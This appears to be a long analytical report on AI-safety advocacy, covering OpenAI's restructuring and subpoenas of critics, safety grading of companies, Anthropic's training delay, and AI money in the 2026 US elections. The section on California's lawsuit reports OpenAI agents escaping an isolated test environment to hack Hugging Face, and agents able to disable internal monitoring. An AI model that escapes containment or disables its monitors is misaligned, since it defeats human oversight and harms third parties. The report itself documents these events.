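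Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, was already suing to stop the change. Two days after the announcement, Encode filed an amicus brief, which lets an outsider to a lawsuit offer the court arguments. Encode (2024) argued that no price could compensate the non-profit for losing control of such a powerful technology. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell publicly supported its position. *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the judge refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring but offered a trial. The court had accepted Encode's brief, but it later rejected one from former OpenAI employees as unhelpful.

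Other advocates focused on the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen wanted California to investigate how much a for-profit OpenAI should pay the non-profit (The Markup, 2025). In April, more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that grew to over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, also joined the effort.

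The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, worked with the Tech Oversight Project to release *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the Midas Project also organised a letter demanding more openness about the restructuring, and that more than 10,000 people signed it.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. But it did not accept its critics' legal case, and ten days later it wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many of the arguments in a petition against the restructuring "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

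### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, the two officials agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for about 20 commitments. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners including Encode's Nathan Calvin.

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
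| Non-profit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Non-profit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a chance of more shares |

The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. According to the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025), the committee already had this power, so the campaign helped preserve an existing safeguard.

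The financial gain is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's value was rising. If 26% was worth $130 billion, the whole company was worth $500 billion. Not For Private Gain estimates that the earlier $30 billion represented 9–19% of OpenAI, a share that would have been worth $45–95 billion at the later valuation, so raising the share to 26% added roughly $35–85 billion. The non-profit also lost its right to profits above the cap, which might eventually have been worth more than that.

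The body responsible for stopping dangerous releases at OpenAI can receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this gives the body a reason to favour speed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called the non-profit's control "illusory". At first, all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the for-profit board, and OpenAI had a year to make a second director independent of it. The non-profit's power to appoint the for-profit's directors depends on a special class of shares, which the non-profit's board could give up.

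Another concession is weaker than the campaigners suggest. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain writes that the attorneys general required the new corporation to adopt the charter. But California's agreement only requires the corporation to publish it, and the campaigners acknowledge that the promise is not legally binding.

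### Did advocates change the deal?

OpenAI's statement in May is unusually good evidence that critics helped change its mind, because companies rarely say so. But the statement also credited the attorneys general, who could have gone to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review more than a year before it ended, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She had therefore started before Encode filed its brief or the former employees signed their letter.

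Bonta also had interests besides safety. OpenAI's assurance that it would stay and grow in California helped win approval, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Asianet Newsable. The first commitment in his agreement is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

The advocates probably improved the terms by supplying legal arguments and making quiet approval politically awkward. Drafts of the agreement would show whether particular safeguards appeared after the groups asked for them.

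Some campaigners thought the deal had failed, and CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported critics' view that it left many gaps. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to reopen the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The jury then unanimously rejected Musk's case in under two hours, according to TIME's *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles*, and OpenAI went ahead with plans to list its shares.

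### OpenAI's subpoenas

During the campaign, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to its critics. By October 2025 at least seven non-profits, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said they had received one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind Encode. He argued that Encode had raised "legitimate questions" by supporting Musk in court and not fully disclosing its funding (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

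OpenAI asked the Midas Project for a list of all its donors, with dates and amounts, and for its documents about OpenAI's governance. It also asked for Calvin's communications about SB 53 while legislators were still debating the bill. These requests went beyond a narrow question about Musk, which would have been reasonable because he gave FLI $10 million in 2015 and FLI has since funded Encode.

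Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of a lawsuit and that OpenAI had only commented on SB 53, not opposed it. In its comments, OpenAI had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from important duties.

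The court also had doubts about how much information OpenAI was seeking. In August a judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta had played in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether the non-profits had to hand over their files. Encode refused to provide any documents, saying Musk did not fund it, and had heard nothing more by October.

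The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, and they embarrassed OpenAI. Its head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. But the subpoenas were costly for small groups. Encode had free legal help, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the year before, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Field that every insurer he approached had refused to cover the group's legal costs. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

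### Grading the companies

FLI's *AI Safety Index* puts pressure on several companies at once. FLI gathers public documents and sends each company a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and preparation for existential risks. FLI averages the grades, and the table shows the overall results of the two editions published in 2025.

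| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− |

No company scored above a D for existential safety in either edition. Four companies' overall grades rose, but that doesn't show that the index changed their conduct. The panel and the list of indicators changed between editions, and a company can raise its grade by disclosing more about what it already does. New legal duties also took effect in Europe in August. Several companies published safety frameworks during this period, but many had promised to do so in Seoul before the first edition.

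FLI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so it is not a neutral grader, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sat on the panel. Publishing the evidence behind the grades lets readers check for bias. If the index influences companies, they should improve faster on the practices it covers than on similar ones it leaves out.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after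 the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. In August, OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

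The attack explains the lawsuit better than advocates' pressure does. Bonta began investigating after the attack, and other states' attorneys general demanded information too, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Bonta's complaint also drew on OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring.

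Advocates may have helped indirectly. The 2025 agreement gave Bonta's office quarterly access to senior OpenAI executives, so his staff probably knew the company better than most regulators did. His office said it had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a *Politico* story. But the main claims Boone describes concern public nuisance and deception, not a breach of that agreement. The lawsuit has not yet forced OpenAI to do anything.

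### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

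This delay is the closest a leading developer has come to what campaigners for a pause want, but there is little evidence that they caused it. Amodei said no incident had prompted it, so outside pressure could have played a part. A simpler explanation is that the company and the campaigners may have acted independently on the same fears, since several of the researchers most worried about AI founded Anthropic before most of the advocacy groups existed.

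The delay may also matter less than it seems. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's 42-day postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of that time. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have made no matching promise.

Sceptics can also point out that a reputation for caution is good for Anthropic's business. But a delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its rivals keep going, so it is better evidence of sincerity than another statement about risk. The delay would be even more convincing if Anthropic published the tests it must pass before training resumes and let outsiders check the results.

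### Relying on insiders

Outsiders usually learn about problems inside AI companies from employees or from the companies themselves. Former OpenAI staff strengthened the campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, and *The OpenAI Files* drew partly on confidential conversations with former employees. Complying fully with the subpoenas would have given OpenAI some material from those conversations, so the subpoenas threatened the Midas Project's sources as well as its budget.

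Three dismissals at OpenAI show how fragile this access is. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety.

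Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides could be partly right. A company has good reasons to control information that might help hackers, and employees can break a legitimate rule even when the concern they raise is valid. Outsiders can't judge the case without seeing the messages to METR and the rules in force at the time.

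Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more cautious. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but not those who report them to an outside evaluator. Advocacy groups can help by finding lawyers for employees and explaining which disclosures the law protects. They can't replace a lost salary for long, and a group with one employee and no insurance may struggle even to protect itself.

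## Election spending in 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first in which the AI industry and its critics both spent heavily. By 6 November, three days after the vote, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on federal races, according to Gage. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million of this, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million.

On this count, supporters of stricter rules outspent their opponents by about 60%, so their successes in November came with a funding advantage. Both sides spent little compared with the political parties. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counts about $4 billion of outside spending on House and Senate races, which would make the AI committees' share less than 2%. President Trump's super PAC alone spent $471 million during the year, according to MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

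### From donor to advertisement

Money can pass through several organisations before it buys an advertisement. The table follows an imaginary gift of $1 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the safety network.

| Step | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| A donor gives $1M to Public First Action | Nothing, unless the donor or the group announces it |
| Public First Action gives it to Public First PAC | The date and amount, with the non-profit listed as the donor |
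| Public First PAC gives it to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democrats | The date and amount |
| Jobs and Democracy pays a firm for an advertisement | The firm, the amount, the purpose and the candidate |

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) uses official filings to trace Public First Action's transfers. The group gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC, which passed nearly all its money on to the other two.

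The last step, election spending, is the most open. Groups must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and in the final 20 days before an election they must report $1,000 or more within 24 hours, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. They also certify, under penalty of perjury, that they did not coordinate with a candidate. But they don't have to include the advertisement itself on the form. For example, Digital Freedom Fund, a committee outside the AI networks, reported $2.97 million to a Florida firm for "printing and postage" in Ohio's Senate race, but its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) doesn't show what the leaflets said.

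Leading the Future, the main industry network, is a super PAC and has to name its donors, but where its money ended up is less clear. The network sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept, 2026; summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

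The finished advertisements often left out AI too. One of Leading the Future's committees praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI. This makes sense for a donor who only needs a friendly candidate to win, but a victory is then little evidence of whether voters agree with the donor about AI.

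### Who paid for the networks

| Network | Main sources of money | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Elect supporters of light federal rules that override state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Elect supporters of binding safety rules in both parties |
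| Guardrails Alliance | Employees of AI companies, unions of teachers and professors | Defeat candidates backed by the industry |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Defeat candidates it links to the industry |

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and the Brockmans jointly gave the same amount. Together with the investment firm, they gave $125 million, according to Koltai. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, so reporters often describe the network as OpenAI's, but the couple gave their own money. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

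Anthropic, by contrast, gave as a company, donating $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and announcing another $20 million in July (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

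Sledge notes that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. The non-profit could easily have complied. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, so even without Anthropic's $40 million it had at least $40 million, far more than the $24.3 million it gave to super PACs. But Anthropic's gifts could still free up other donations for elections by paying for lobbying and issue campaigns that those donations would otherwise have had to fund. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) described one such campaign, a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

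The populist committees were much smaller, and they wanted politicians to see AI money as a liability rather than to elect champions of AI safety. Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election advertisements in October, with a budget of $1.2 million, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

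Guardrails Alliance may have had its biggest effect before those advertisements ran. It had helped to organise technology workers against the industry's political spending, and around the end of September Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from such workers. If the group's organising caused the withdrawal, it cost Leading the Future about 20 times Guardrails Alliance's advertising budget. But Brockman may have had other reasons. Leading the Future had achieved little with its spending by then, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

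### Why the totals differ

Some published figures for AI money are more than twice the $72.3 million in Gage's count. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

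These figures measure money coming in, while Gage's measures what super PACs reported spending directly for or against federal candidates. A rough calculation for Leading the Future shows how large the difference can be:

- Announced fundraising: $140 million
- Brockman's withdrawn donation: −$25 million
- Money left after the election: −$20 million
- Direct spending by the industry's side: −$28 million
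- Remainder: $67 million

If the $140 million never included the withdrawn donation, $92 million remains. Some of it probably paid for staff, consultants and advertising about AI policy in general, and some may have been pledges that donors never paid. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI super PACs also spent money on state elections, which a count of federal races leaves out.

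The remainder probably also includes the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, which advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer found that the group spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to build the list, or about a dollar per name.

Counts of direct spending differ as well. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a rival tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Such gaps can arise from the choice of source. In the South Carolina race, Gage found $3.2 million of industry spending in official records and $4.8 million in press reports.

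Gage's figures come from a tracker run by Transformer. The tracker collects new filings every six hours, according to *About This Tracker*. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from AI safety donors. Readers can check the amounts against official records, but the tracker's labels are more debatable. The tracker groups Anthropic's allies and the populists together as "pro-safety", although the populists care mainly about who controls AI.

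Super PACs had to file fuller accounts by 3 December, covering the period to 23 November. These reports can correct the totals for direct spending but are unlikely to change them much, because committees had already reported almost all their late advertising under the 24-hour rule. They are mainly useful for showing late donors, overheads and the cash each committee has left for 2028.

### The Bores race

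The most expensive contest between the networks was the Democratic primary on 23 June in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for the open seat. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

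Other counts are lower. The Intercept found that the two main networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores, or 42% of their primary spending. The $27 million probably includes spending by allied committees, such as one funded by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. No AI network had backed Lasher, but former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

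Both networks therefore failed. Bores, a prominent author of AI laws, lost as Leading the Future wanted, but the seat went to Lasher, who has similar policies. Public First and its allies spent more than twice as much as their opponents and still lost. The attacks may not have caused Bores's defeat, because Lasher was already the favourite.

Adam Kovacevich, founder of the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the networks were trying to send a message to other politicians as well as win the seat. Leading the Future wanted lawmakers to expect attacks if they regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First wanted them to expect help. Legislators who watched the race could have drawn either lesson. Bores said the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

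After the primaries, Leading the Future became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where spending may buy goodwill but can't change who wins.

### Results in November

The table shows the main results that Gage reports, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats.

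| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, candidates supported | Won: Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Flint (Montana), Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First, candidates supported | Won: Rutinel (Colorado), Poindexter (Ohio), Brooks (Pennsylvania), Wiener (California) | Won: Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). Lost: De La Cruz and Mealer (Texas), Marques (Alabama), Singer (Florida) |
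| Populist committees, candidates opposed | Lost: Gomez (California) | Lost: Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan, Flint, Feely, Buckhout |

Public First's most notable winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now be able to write federal bills. Curi reports that Leading the Future had also backed Feely and Gomez, which makes its record slightly worse than the table suggests. A separate pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost.

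Gage gives the populists' record as 11 wins out of 11. That total covers ten different candidates, because both committees opposed Jon Husted of Ohio and he is counted twice.

### Money or the Democratic wave?

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and nine of the populists' ten targets were Republicans. Many of the nine would probably have lost anyway. PaidForPolitics found the same pattern among much richer groups. The main Democratic super PACs for the Senate and the House put 100% and 91% of their general-election money behind winners, compared with 3% and 4% for their Republican counterparts. These win rates are a poor measure of how well the groups campaigned.

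Party also predicts the results of the AI networks' candidates better than views on AI do. The table lists 12 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported, excluding Wiener, whose San Francisco seat is safe for Democrats. All four Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost.

In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry's network, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Public First's strategy of supporting both parties had mixed results, for reasons that may have had little to do with AI. In a good Republican year, its Republicans might have done well and its Democrats badly.

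The defeat of Jimmy Gomez is better evidence for the populists. Gomez was a Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain the result. But it was only one race, and voters had many other reasons to choose between the two.

The South Carolina race is some evidence that industry money can backfire. Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her, even though Leading the Future's committees spent millions of dollars supporting Graham. Researchers could test this by measuring how far Republicans with industry backing fell behind Republicans without it in similar districts. They would have to account for how the networks choose races, since a committee that spends only where its candidate is in trouble will seem to cause defeats.

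### How much voters cared about AI

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported much lower figures from October polls. When *The New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem.

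These results are consistent, because a voter can call AI a major factor and say the same about prices, healthcare and immigration. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so its 56% includes people who were worried about electricity bills and had no opinion on AI safety. Voters rejected data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on the same day.

Campaigns treated AI as an important issue. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among the subjects of Democratic advertising. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, although this theme had performed weakly in message tests.

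Hashim and colleagues concluded before the vote that AI played a small but meaningful part, and that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of it. Small effects can still decide close races. Suppose that 3% of voters choose entirely on AI and that two-thirds of them prefer the candidate who wants stricter rules. That candidate gains a net advantage of one percentage point:

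3% × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1 percentage point

An effect this small would decide only very close contests, and the swing that flipped more than 40 House seats was much larger. The simplest reading is that AI helped Democrats a little in an election they would have won anyway. Politicians may still act on the more dramatic interpretation, especially if they remember the 56%.

### Can a company fund civil society?

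Anthropic supplied 40–50% of the money that Public First Action, a non-profit, is known to have raised by July, and the rules the group supports would apply to Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter limits on political money, groups Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big AI". It argues that donors on both sides are trying to shape the rules for their own industry and drown out ordinary voters.

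Conservative critics direct the charge mainly at Anthropic. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argues that organisations warning about AI depend on support from the company's allies.

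Regulation could plausibly help a large company. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance. The same cost would be almost nothing for Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic might then welcome the law despite the cost, because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

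The main reply is that SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt start-ups from their strictest requirements. In this example, a company at the laws' $500 million revenue threshold would pay 1% of its revenue. The laws therefore do little to protect Anthropic from new competitors.

The rules may still give Anthropic an advantage over other large developers, since they mostly require practices it already follows. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 only after Wiener had weakened the bill. That is consistent with wanting moderate rules, but it doesn't show whether the motive was conviction, self-interest or both. A rule that benefits a donor can also be good for the public.

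Leading the Future is a business lobby, so it falls outside civil society. Guardrails Alliance has a stronger claim to belong because its money comes from unions and individual employees, though many of them work in the industry. Public First Action falls somewhere between the two. It apparently has enough other money to survive without Anthropic's.

Public First Action would best show its independence from Anthropic by campaigning for a rule that Anthropic publicly opposed. A full list of the group's other donors would also help, because some of them may have money in Anthropic.
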